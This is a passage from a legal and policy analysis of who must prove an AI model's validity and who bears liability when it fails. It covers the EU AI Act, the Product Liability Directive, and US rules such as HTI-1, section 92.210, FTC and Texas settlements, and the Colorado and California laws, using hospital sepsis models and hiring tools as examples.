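If the vendor had limited the intended purpose to Dutch hospitals, it would have had much less to show. The Portuguese hospital would then be using the model outside its intended purpose, like the district hospital in the next case.

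### A hospital that extends the use

The district hospital wants to run an intensive-care sepsis model on its general wards. The vendor's documents cover only intensive care, so this use would depart from the instructions, which a deployer must follow.

It is less clear whether the hospital would become a provider. The rule on changing a system's purpose covers only systems that were not already high-risk, and this one was, so the remaining question is whether the hospital has substantially modified it. If the hospital retrained the model on ward patients without the vendor having planned for it, it would almost certainly become a provider. The harder case is running exactly the same software on another floor. The definition requires "a change to an AI system", and one can argue that the hospital has changed only where it uses the system. The opposing argument is that the intended purpose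 is part of what the provider assessed, so a new purpose makes it a different system in law. Schnurr's example of a retailer that applies an unchanged hiring tool to more jobs raises a similar difficulty.

If the Act is read as making the hospital a provider, the hospital would need a new conformity assessment covering the wards, a risk management system, its own technical documentation and a monitoring plan. It could demand the vendor's documentation and access for testing, but few district hospitals could meet all these requirements. On the other reading, the hospital would be a deployer in breach of its duties and would have no right to the vendor's evidence.

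The hospital would do better to ask the vendor to extend the intended purpose to general wards. The vendor would then need evidence from those wards. It doesn't have any, but the hospital could help provide it.

### A general-purpose model used for hiring

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as a high-risk use. Suppose a company licenses a general-purpose chat system, uses it to rank CVs and gives recruiters a shortlist. Schnurr concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has changed the purpose of one that was not high-risk. This applies even though the company left the underlying model unchanged. The system may still be high-risk if a recruiter makes the final choice. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, notes that a tool can be high-risk if it materially influences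 the decision.

If the vendor's terms forbid use for hiring or any other high-risk purpose, and its marketing is consistent with them, the company still has to meet every duty of a provider, but the vendor doesn't have to supply the documentation or access listed in Article 25(2). The company would have only its own tests and whatever it can obtain about the model under Article 53 to show that the system ranks applicants accurately. It would also breach its licence. The vendor probably intends the exception to make this use very hard to carry out lawfully, and it has that effect.

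Many vendors would find it hard to rely on such a clause. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a ban in the terms of service isn't enough if the vendor's examples or product positioning promote high-risk uses. DLA Piper (2026) observes that many general-purpose providers advertise uses in recruitment and human resources. In that case the system would count as high-risk from the start, and the vendor would be its provider. A company that used the product as advertised could then be a deployer. The burden of proof for the same use of the same system can therefore fall on either company, depending on how the vendor marketed it.

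A model needs other components, such as an interface, to become a system under the Act. A company that builds a hiring tool around a bare model has therefore developed its own system and is the provider from the beginning. Article 25(4) requires it to have a written agreement with the model's maker, with no exception for uses the maker forbids. A maker whose terms forbid hiring is unlikely to sign one.

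Schnurr also describes a much more common situation, in which a company gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant and some recruiters use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. It is unclear whether this makes the company a provider. If the threshold for becoming a provider were low, a great many ordinary employers would be providers of high-risk systems.

### Missing standards and guidance

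The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and "sufficiently representative" data, and it leaves the detail to harmonised standards. A provider that follows one of these standards is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards in May 2023. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the delay was one reason the high-risk rules were postponed. By October 2026 one standard had appeared, on providers' quality management. The rest, including any that would help a provider decide how much accuracy is enough, were still in development.

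Other guidance is also late or unfinished. The Commission's draft on classifying high-risk systems is not binding, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026) reports that the final version is due by the end of 2026. The Commission is preparing guidelines on Article 25, which could settle whether the district hospital becomes a provider. Its guidance on monitoring after sale, with a template, is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for hiring tools begin to apply.

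The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may also recommend voluntary contract terms for the agreements between providers and their suppliers under Article 25(4). It doesn't seem to have published any yet. The Commission has separate clauses for public bodies that buy high-risk AI, the *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), but these have no official status.

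### Schnurr's proposals for sharing information

Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, proposes how the AI Office should interpret Article 25(4). He wrote both papers for CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators, companies and universities. His main proposals are:

- A supplier should owe information only if it has a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Information from companies further up the chain should pass from one contract to the next.
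- Suppliers should be able to rule out high-risk uses in their terms. This should not protect a supplier in such a contract if it knew of the high-risk use and accepted it.
- Providers should be able to request only what they need to meet a specific duty. They should be entitled to more from a supplier whose component has more influence on the system's risks.
- General information should be public, more sensitive information should go to the provider in confidence, and the most sensitive should go to a regulator or a trusted third party.

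The case for limiting the duty is strongest for small, replaceable parts. An AI agent that screens applicants might consult an online search service while it runs. The search company may not know this, and it could hardly sign an agreement with every such user. Schnurr also fears that suppliers facing unlimited requests would refuse to serve high-risk fields such as medicine.

The proposals are harder to defend for a model that a whole system depends on. Suppose a hiring company buys a system from one firm, and the system uses another firm's model. Under Schnurr's scheme, the hiring company can ask only the firm it bought from. If that firm negotiated weak rights with the model's maker, the hiring company can't get the missing test results, even if its own compliance depends on them. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) largely doesn't cover these earlier links in the supply chain and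 wants guidance on them.

Letting suppliers rule out high-risk uses also goes beyond the wording of the Act. When the EU's legislators amended Article 25 in 2026, they left the exception for suppliers who do this in paragraph 2 and did not add one to paragraph 4. Schnurr reads one in to keep the burden proportionate, but large model makers would gain most from the power to exclude high-risk uses. CERRE discloses that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which the papers appeared, and says they bear no responsibility for the content. Schnurr's safeguard against superficial exclusions would count against suppliers who market to high-risk users, but the three companies still have a commercial interest in how narrowly the duty applies.

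Restricting requests to what is "necessary" also creates a practical problem, because a provider may not know which questions matter until it has seen the evidence. For example, someone who did not know that Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotics as an input would not have known to ask how accurate it was before treatment. Schnurr partly addresses this by proposing that suppliers volunteer some information, especially about updates. His list of possible disclosures includes how performance varies between settings and what could reduce it. This would be very useful to a buyer, but he offers the list as a starting point for discussion.

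Sending sensitive evidence to a regulator or third party would protect trade secrets, but the provider would have to rely on someone else's judgement of whether the evidence fits its setting. Schnurr notes that Article 25(4) currently gives no separate legal basis for sending it to either. He also accepts that contracts have limits, because one party may have far more power or information than the other, and cooperation may break down when something goes wrong.

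A district hospital that remains a deployer would gain little directly from Schnurr's proposals, which cover what suppliers owe providers. He leaves the information that providers owe deployers under Article 13 for later work. Even if the AI Office adopted all his proposals, the hospital would still need a contract to get the vendor's test results or permission to run its own test.

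## Who must show validity under United States health, consumer and state law?

In the United States, who must show validity depends on what the model is for, how the vendor advertises it and which state the deployer is in. There is no general AI law that divides the duty as the EU AI Act does. A federal rule that makes vendors disclose how they validated hospital models ends on 28 December 2026, and new rules on automated decisions take effect in Colorado and California on 1 January 2027.

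### What FDA clearance tells a new hospital

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI models that count as medical devices before their makers can sell them. By the end of 2025 it had authorised about 1,450, according to Conteh and colleagues. Most reach the market through clearance, which means the FDA has found the device substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The new device must have the same intended use as the older one and be about as safe and effective.

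Clearance therefore means that the FDA accepted the maker's evidence for a stated use. It doesn't show that the model works with a particular hospital's monitors, patients and staff, and the FDA doesn't require the maker to test at each buyer's site. If the stated use is intensive care, the clearance doesn't cover general wards.

A model can perform well in tests before sale and much worse in use. Conteh and colleagues describe a COVID-19 diagnostic model with an AUC above 0.95 on open datasets and about 0.70 in use across several hospitals. They caution that many such gaps come from weak research done before FDA review, so this isn't evidence that cleared products usually fail. They also cite an approved model for detecting blood clots in the lungs, tested on 11,736 scans from routine practice. It was right about 99.9% of the scans it marked as clear. That is a strong result, but the figure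 would be lower at a hospital where more of the scans show a clot.

Many hospital models never go through this review. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must, among other conditions, let clinicians check the basis of a recommendation for themselves. Epic's first sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance.

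### The model cards that end on 28 December 2026

The main federal source of evidence on models built into hospital records software has been a rule called HTI-1, issued by the government's health technology office, ONC (for a time called ASTP). Hospitals need certified records software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so ONC can set conditions for the software's vendors. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes HTI-1 as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in such software.

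Since January 2025, a vendor whose certified software offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes", often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they cover:

- the tool's developer and source of funding
- the purpose and the patients it is meant for
- the training data
- the validation method and the results
- known risks and limitations
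- plans for upkeep and monitoring.

HTI-1 did not require a test in a new setting. A vendor with no results from outside its own data could mark that entry as unavailable. Even an entry marked this way is useful, because the district hospital could have learned from it that nobody had tested the sepsis model on anyone but the developer's own patients.

On 26 October 2026 ONC released the final version of *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, which removes the model cards and a related duty on vendors to manage the tools' risks. ONC had proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria, as the California Attorney General (2026) noted in a letter comparing the cards to nutrition labels. The final rule drops 14, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, so ONC abandoned more than half of the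 planned removals but still removed the model cards.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination. The first point is probably right, but it is weak because, as some public comments pointed out, the cards' main readers are the hospital staff who choose and oversee tools. The government's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers the whole of HTI-5, so it doesn't show what the cards cost. A vendor has to write a card only once for all its customers, whereas without the rule each hospital has to negotiate for the same facts.

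Hospitals can still save the existing cards before 28 December. Nonalgorithmic advises them to then write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and ask for the attributes again with every model update.

### The hospital's own duty under section 92.210

The discrimination rule that ONC relies on is 45 CFR 92.210, part of the 2024 regulations under the Affordable Care Act. It applies to health organisations that receive federal funds, which includes nearly all hospitals. They must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers AI models. Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to do two things:

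1. Identify tools that use any of those characteristics as an input.
2. Reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

What counts as reasonable depends partly on the hospital's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, and what the developer told the hospital. A teaching hospital with a data science team would have to do more than a district hospital.

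This duty requires the deployer to look for only one kind of failure, discrimination. A sepsis model that misses two-thirds of cases in every group may be useless but not discriminatory. The duty to identify tools also has a gap. The spending-based algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues audited was biased against Black patients but did not use race as an input, so a hospital that checked only the inputs would have missed the bias. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but the hospital would need to compare the algorithm's results across groups to find the bias.

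HTI-5 makes this duty harder to meet. The model cards had to show whether a tool used race, sex and similar characteristics, which a hospital must find out in the first step. ONC has removed the cards partly because section 92.210 exists, but that section doesn't require vendors to answer a hospital's questions.

### What the Joint Commission and CHAI recommend

The Joint Commission accredits most US hospitals. In September 2025 it published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance comes closer to asking for local validation than any of the federal rules do. Under the guidance, a hospital should ask the vendor before buying how it tested the tool and checked it for bias, and whether the hospital can validate the tool on a sample that represents its own patients. Once the tool is in use,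 the hospital should monitor it, with more effort where the risk to patients is greater.

The guidance is voluntary, and a hospital doesn't lose its accreditation for ignoring it. It gives hospitals questions to ask vendors, but it gives vendors no reason to answer other than to make a sale. CHAI publishes a model card that follows much of HTI-1's list, so hospitals that want to keep the old disclosures can ask vendors to fill it in.

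### Workado and the 98% claim

Consumer protection law requires sellers to have evidence for the factual claims they make in advertising their products. Two cases show how this applies to AI.

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as over 98% accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. It also said it had developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, brought a complaint in April 2025. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the underlying model was built to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers submitted marketing content. On AI-generated text that wasn't academic, it was right about 53% of the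 time.

An FTC official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". That comparison may be unfair, since the 53% figure covers only AI-generated text and the FTC's analysis gives no figure for human writing. A detector that caught half of all AI text and never flagged human writing would be much better than a coin toss. Either way, 53% is far below 98%. Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

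Under the order, any claim Workado makes about how well its detection products work must not be misleading, and Workado must have "competent and reliable evidence" for it. The evidence must be sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness. Workado must have it when it first makes a claim and, as CyberScoop reported, each time it repeats the claim. It must also retain the evidence. The proposed order required Workado to describe that evidence on its product pages within a day of making a claim.

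None of this requires Workado to test its detector on marketing copy. It could comply by advertising 98% accuracy "on academic essays", if it can support that figure, and leaving people with other kinds of text to find out how accurate the detector is on theirs. That would still be an improvement, because a marketing firm would know that the figure didn't cover its kind of text.

### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

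Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for doctors and nurses. At least four large Texas hospitals were sending Pieces patient data in real time. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is a statement that the model has made up. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General alleged that the advertised error rates were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied breaking the law and settled without paying a penalty.

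A rate that low is very hard to prove. If reviewers check n independent summaries and find no severe errors, the highest true rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n. To support a claim of 1 per 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries against the patients' records and find no severe errors. The reported rate also depends on what counts as severe. A company that doesn't count wrong dosages that a nurse would probably notice will report a lower rate than one that counts them.

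The settlement, which runs for five years, deals with this second problem. If Pieces advertises a measure of its product's accuracy, it must either explain what the measure means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor to substantiate the product's performance. It must also tell its customers the type of data used to train the model, the product's purpose and limitations, and any harmful uses or misuses that Pieces knows of or reasonably could know of.

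The settlement gives Pieces' customers more than the Workado order gives Workado's, because Pieces must make some disclosures regardless of what it advertises. But it doesn't require Pieces to test at each new hospital. A hospital would learn how Pieces measured its errors elsewhere, but not how many errors to expect in its own notes, which may use different abbreviations and templates.

Both cases bind only the company involved, but other sellers can see from them what regulators expect. A buyer can use this by asking for a specific written claim. A vendor that states in writing that its sepsis model "performs equally well on general wards" needs evidence from general wards. If the vendor refuses to make the claim, that is also useful for the hospital to know. The hospital can't sue under the federal law, because only the FTC can. Texas law allows private suits but excludes business customers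 with assets of $25 million or more, which rules out most sizeable hospitals.

### Colorado's retreat

Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024, covering decisions in areas such as hiring, lending, housing and health care. It would have given developers and deployers a duty of care to protect people from discrimination by these systems. Developers would have had to give deployers documentation that included how they had evaluated the system's performance before selling it. Deployers would have had to adopt a risk management policy, assess the system's impact before using it, and review the system every year.

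None of it took effect. The legislature postponed the start date from February to June 2026, and xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued to block the law with the Justice Department's support. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies from 1 January 2027. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) compares the two versions. The replacement drops the impact assessment, the risk policy and the annual review. Deployers must mainly tell people that they use the technology and, after an unfavourable decision, explain the technology's role and offer a human review where commercially reasonable.

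The developer keeps a shorter list of duties. It must give each deployer:

- a statement of the intended uses and of known harmful or inappropriate ones
- the categories of training data, as far as it knows them
- known limitations, including circumstances in which nobody should use the product
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review
- notice of updates likely to affect the product's performance materially.

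Suppose a Colorado warehouse company buys a tool that ranks job applicants, and the developer built it on applications for office jobs. The company should learn that the tool was meant for office jobs and roughly what data went into it, but it has no right to accuracy figures. Requiring disclosure only of "known" limitations also favours a developer that has never tested the tool on warehouse applicants, because it has no poor result to disclose. Under the testing profession's standards, the developer would have to warn buyers about a likely use that nobody had investigated. Whether a lack of testing counts as a "known limitation" in Colorado is open to argument.

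The liability rules partly make up for this. In a discrimination case, the court divides fault between developer and deployer according to their relative responsibility. The developer is liable only for uses it intended, marketed, configured or contracted for. As with the EU's "intended purpose", a developer that advertises broadly takes on more risk, and a deployer that goes beyond the advertised use bears the liability alone.

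Except in employment decisions, the documentation duties in Colorado's law don't apply to organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, their contractors or medical devices that the FDA oversees. A Colorado hospital can therefore use the law to demand a list of known limitations for software that ranks job applicants, but not for a model that ranks patients by risk of sepsis.

Enforcement is also uncertain. Only the Attorney General can enforce the documentation duties, so a deployer can't sue a developer that withholds the list. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that the Attorney General agreed not to enforce the old law or its replacement until a court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The detailed rules were still in draft when the Attorney General held a public hearing on 26 October. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal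 law may override even the replacement.

### California puts the duty on the user

California's new rules on automated decisions under the state's consumer privacy law also take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply to the business that uses the technology. DLA Piper (2026) notes that they give developers no obligations like those in Colorado.

Under one provision, a business that lets software make significant decisions about people generally has to let them opt out or appeal to a human. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes an exception for tools used solely to assess whether someone can do a job or a course. The exception applies only if the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. As under the federal employment guidelines of 1978, the employer needs evidence for its own use of the tool but has no statutory right to get it from the vendor.

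It may be that few employers have to produce that evidence in practice. An employer without it can offer the opt-out or the appeal instead. The rules also don't apply if a person who understands the output reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision, so a company whose recruiters do this with every shortlist doesn't have to show that the ranking is valid.

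Two other state laws encourage testing without requiring it. Connecticut's 2026 act lets courts treat an employer's own anti-bias testing as a mitigating factor in a discrimination case, according to Arnold & Porter. California's SB 813, also in force from January, sets up a voluntary scheme for independent organisations to assess AI systems, according to Sen. McNerney's office. An outside assessor could see evidence that a vendor won't show its customers, but a vendor that expects a poor result can choose not to take part.

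### What a deployer without access can demand

| Rule | What a deployer can get from the vendor | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA clearance | The product's labelling, plus a public summary of the evidence | In force, but many decision-support tools fall outside it |
| HTI-1 | 31 attributes, including validation and performance | Ends on 28 December |
| Section 92.210 | Nothing, because the duty is on the hospital | In force |
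| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Whatever the vendor agrees to provide | Voluntary |
| Workado order | Claims backed by evidence | Binds Workado only |
| Pieces settlement | Definitions and methods behind its figures, training data type, limitations | Binds Pieces only |
| Colorado | Intended uses, training data categories, known limitations, update notices | Starts on 1 January, with enforcement on hold and most health care exempt |
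| California | Nothing comparable to Colorado | Starts on 1 January |

HTI-1 is the only entry that gives deployers across a whole sector a right to performance figures for tools the FDA hasn't reviewed, and that right ends in three weeks. None of the rules gives a deployer the right to test a model on its own past cases before buying it. Neither does the EU AI Act, but it requires providers of high-risk systems to state an accuracy level in the instructions. From 28 December, a US hospital that buys a sepsis model outside the FDA's review will have no federal right to the vendor's information about how the model works, though it will have a federal duty to look for discrimination in it.

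## Who pays when the model fails, and what do present contracts say?

When a model harms someone, the injured person may have a claim against the vendor, the deployer or both, and a regulator may penalise either company. The contract between the two companies can settle only how they share the loss.

Suppose a vendor releases a sepsis model in the EU in 2027. The instructions cover adult intensive care, but a district hospital runs the model on general wards. Nurses come to rely on the alerts and check patients less often. One patient develops sepsis and the model gives no alert. She gets antibiotics eight hours late and loses a leg. Her losses come to €800,000. The hospital pays the vendor €50,000 a year for the model.

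### The patient's claim against the vendor

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, requires a manufacturer to compensate people harmed by its defective product even if it was not at fault. Software counts as a product. According to the directive's recitals, its opening explanatory paragraphs, this includes software supplied over the internet, and the provider of an AI system is a manufacturer.

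The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property that the owner doesn't use exclusively for work, and loss of private data. Discrimination and purely financial loss don't qualify on their own. The sepsis patient can therefore claim under it, but a job applicant whom a model wrongly rejects can't, and neither can a hospital whose only loss is a wasted licence fee.

The patient has to prove that the model was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect or as the law requires. Whether a model is defective is a narrower question than whether it is valid, because a model that only wastes nurses' time may be invalid without being unsafe.

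One missed case doesn't prove a defect, because a model that catches 80% of sepsis cases misses one in five even when it works as promised. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, the court must consider its failure to do so, and the recitals give the example of a smoke alarm. A sepsis model has a similar purpose, but people expect a smoke alarm to be more reliable and to go off in nearly every fire. The patient would have a stronger case if she could show that the model misses far more patients on wards than in intensive care, and that the vendor could have foreseen its use on wards.

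The vendor will reply that its instructions covered only intensive care. That limit would greatly reduce what the vendor has to show under the AI Act, but it gives less protection in a defective-product claim, because the court has to consider any reasonably foreseeable use, including misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. Ward use was probably foreseeable if other customers often run the model on wards, or if sales staff encouraged them to. A warning in the manual isn't enough to make a defective product safe.

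The vendor's one fairly good counter-argument is that the recitals describe foreseeable use partly as the result of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Once the AI Act's duties for medical devices apply in August 2028, a hospital that departs from the instructions will be breaking the law, and courts will have to decide whether such use can still be foreseeable.

### Getting evidence out of the vendor

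If the patient presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, Article 9 requires the vendor to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The vendor may have to compile new documents from its records. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. A patient who sues may therefore see test reports that the hospital couldn't get when it bought the model.

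Under Article 10, the court presumes that the model was defective if:

- the vendor fails to disclose relevant evidence
- the patient shows that the model doesn't comply with a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm
- or the patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

The last of these probably won't help her. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, whereas a sepsis model misses some cases even when it is working properly.

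If proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure, the injured person needs to show only that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is likely, and the court then presumes it. The recitals mention machine learning as a possible source of such difficulty, and she doesn't have to explain how the model works. The vendor can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules work less well when nobody has tested the model in the new setting. A vendor that never tested it on wards has no ward results to disclose, which isn't the same as refusing to disclose them. The missing test leads to a presumption only if a safety rule required the test. The hospital also holds the best evidence about the wards, because it has the alerts and the diagnoses. Article 9 covers only the two sides in the lawsuit, so if the patient sues only the vendor, national law decides whether a court can order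 the hospital to hand over its records. That gives the patient a practical reason to sue the hospital as well.

### What the vendor can and can't use as a defence

A vendor isn't liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. That would be hard to prove for the sepsis model, because running a model on past patients is a standard method. Whether the vendor itself tried to discover the defect doesn't matter.

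The defence suits a surprise such as COVID-19 better, but a vendor may still lose it over time. Under the Directive, what people could have discovered while the product was still within the manufacturer's control also counts, and a vendor keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. By the end of 2020, a vendor could have found out how its model performed on COVID-19 patients.

The hospital's failure to test doesn't reduce what the vendor owes the patient, because Article 13 rules out reductions for a third party's contribution to the damage. The court can reduce the award if the patient herself was at fault. Under Article 15, no contract, including the vendor's contract with the hospital, can limit or exclude the vendor's liability to her.

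If the sepsis tool contains another company's model, she may be able to claim from that company too. The model's maker can defend itself by proving that the tool's design or the tool builder's instructions caused the defect. But if the builder used a free open-source model that its maker supplied outside any commercial activity, the maker is exempt and the builder is liable for the model's defects.

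### When the hospital becomes the manufacturer

The Directive does not cover a hospital that only uses a model. The hospital becomes liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the model outside the vendor's control and then puts it into service. Retraining on local patients' data could count as a substantial modification. But a modification that the vendor authorises is within the vendor's control, so a vendor that recommends local retraining, as Epic did for its second sepsis model, would probably remain liable for the retrained model.

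For products covered by EU safety rules, those rules decide which modifications are substantial. It is therefore as unclear under the Directive as under the AI Act whether running an unchanged model on another ward counts as a substantial modification. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that anyone who becomes a provider under the Act by modifying a general-purpose model should also count as a manufacturer under the Directive. Companies would then at least be treated consistently under both laws.

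They also suggest keeping a copy of the original model. If a modified model produces something harmful, investigators can run the same case on the original. If the original handles it properly, the modification is probably to blame. This is a sensible way to investigate a botched retraining, but it doesn't help with the district hospital. The hospital changed nothing, so there is only one version to run, and the dispute is about who should have tested it on ward patients.

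### Which countries have acted

The Directive applies to products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to put it into national law. Many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a review from late summer, counted only three that had done so: Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia. Twelve had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

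Germany has since passed its product liability reform, according to a statement from the governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) gave 8 October as the date of the parliamentary vote. Austria is further behind. Its public consultation ended on 12 November, and as of 4 December the government had still not sent a bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

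These delays matter because an injured person generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law contains it. If the model the Portuguese hospital bought, which was built on Dutch records, harms a patient before Portugal passes its overdue law, the patient will have to rely on existing Portuguese law, though the courts must interpret it in line with the Directive as far as they can.

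National laws will also differ a little. Finland will continue to exclude the defence based on the state of scientific knowledge, and Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals may make it easier for claimants to show that proof is too difficult. Models sold before the deadline stay under the old rules. But if a later update substantially modifies a model, under the recitals it counts as coming onto the market on the date of the update.

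A second EU law would have helped people who sue deployers. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act is enough. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

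The AI Act doesn't fill this gap, because it mainly sets duties that regulators enforce. Without the second directive, a patient suing the hospital or a job applicant suing an employer depends on national rules of proof.

### The hospital's negligence

In the United States, the patient would probably sue the hospital first, partly because courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. She would have to show that the hospital owed her a duty of care, that it fell short of reasonable care, and that this caused her injury.

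The hospital owes its patients a duty of care, so the argument would be over whether a reasonable hospital would have tested the model on its own wards before relying on it. Common practice is evidence of what is reasonable, so the patient's lawyers could point out that most US hospitals with predictive AI say they check it for accuracy. They could also cite the Joint Commission's guidance.

The hospital could still be liable for not testing its model even if few other hospitals test theirs. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to pick up weather reports, even though radios were not yet standard equipment. Courts give professional custom more weight when they judge a doctor's treatment decisions, but testing software before use is more like equipping a tug than treating a patient.

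Causation may be harder to prove. The patient has to show that earlier antibiotics would probably have saved her leg, and that the staff would have given them if the hospital had taken proper care. If the wards missed just as many cases before they had the model, the hospital can argue that the model made no difference. A silent trial would also have produced useful evidence on this point, though not necessarily in the hospital's favour.

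### *Mobley v. Workday*

A vendor can also be liable for a decision that its customer was supposed to make. Derek Mobley and three other job applicants are suing Workday, whose software screens applications for many employers. They allege discrimination on grounds including race, age and disability. Workday was not the employer, so the main legal issue has been whether it can be liable at all.

In an earlier ruling, the court accepted that Workday could be its customers' agent. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that this depended largely on how much of the decision the software made. Employers had plausibly handed over their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. In May 2025 the court let Mobley notify other applicants who might join the age claim (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class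 Action*). An order of 6 March 2026 dealt with parts of a later complaint. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* concludes that the order changed little.

*California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes the latest ruling, of 22 June 2026. Judge Rita Lin let claims under California's employment discrimination law go ahead because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. She rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on its customers' liability, because under California law an agent is directly liable for what it does itself on an employer's behalf. She dismissed one applicant's new race claim and struck out a theory that Workday was liable as an employer, because both had been added without the court's permission.

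Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that the case will continue. These rulings concern which claims can proceed, and the court has not decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

If the claims succeed, a hiring vendor might have to defend its product's results in workplaces it has never studied, which would give it a strong reason to ask for its customers' data. The legal theory behind the claims is harder to apply to the sepsis model, which alerts a nurse and leaves the decision to staff. A vendor can therefore reduce its risk by leaving more of the decision to its customer, even if the customer's recruiters then simply accept the ranking.

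### The regulators' part

A regulator can act against the vendor or the hospital whether or not the patient sues, but any fine goes to the state, not the patient. In 2027 the AI Act's high-risk duties don't yet apply to the sepsis model, so EU regulators would rely mainly on medical device law. If the same thing happened in late 2028, the hospital would have breached its duty to follow the instructions. The vendor might not have breached any duty if it sold the model only for intensive care.

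The company that has to answer to the regulator may therefore not be the one that pays the patient. But a regulatory breach can also affect the patient's claim, because a vendor's product can be presumed defective if the vendor breached a mandatory safety requirement. Where national law allows it, the companies can agree that one will reimburse the other for a penalty, but that agreement doesn't bind the regulator when it decides whom to penalise.

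### Warranties and disclaimers

American sales law includes a promise that fits the district hospital almost exactly. Under section 2-315 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, a seller warrants that goods are fit for the buyer's particular purpose if, at the time of the contract, it has reason to know:

1. what that purpose is
2. that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill or judgement to choose something suitable.

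A hospital would have a good claim if it had told the vendor it needed a model for general wards and then bought the one the vendor recommended.

But vendors can easily exclude this warranty with a conspicuous written statement under Section 2-316, and selling a product "as is" usually has the same effect. It is also unsettled how far the Code, which covers goods, applies to software that a customer uses over the internet.

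A general disclaimer usually won't cancel an express promise in the contract, such as a promise that the model detects at least 75% of sepsis cases on general wards. A salesperson's spoken assurance is much harder to enforce, because many contracts state that the written document is the whole agreement.

### Hold-harmless clauses

Hospitals have often accepted terms that go further than a disclaimer. In 2009 Ross Koppel and David Kreda described in the medical journal *JAMA* how vendors of hospital software used "hold harmless" clauses to avoid liability even when their products contributed to patients' injuries. The vendors justified the clauses by saying that trained clinicians should notice and correct the software's mistakes.

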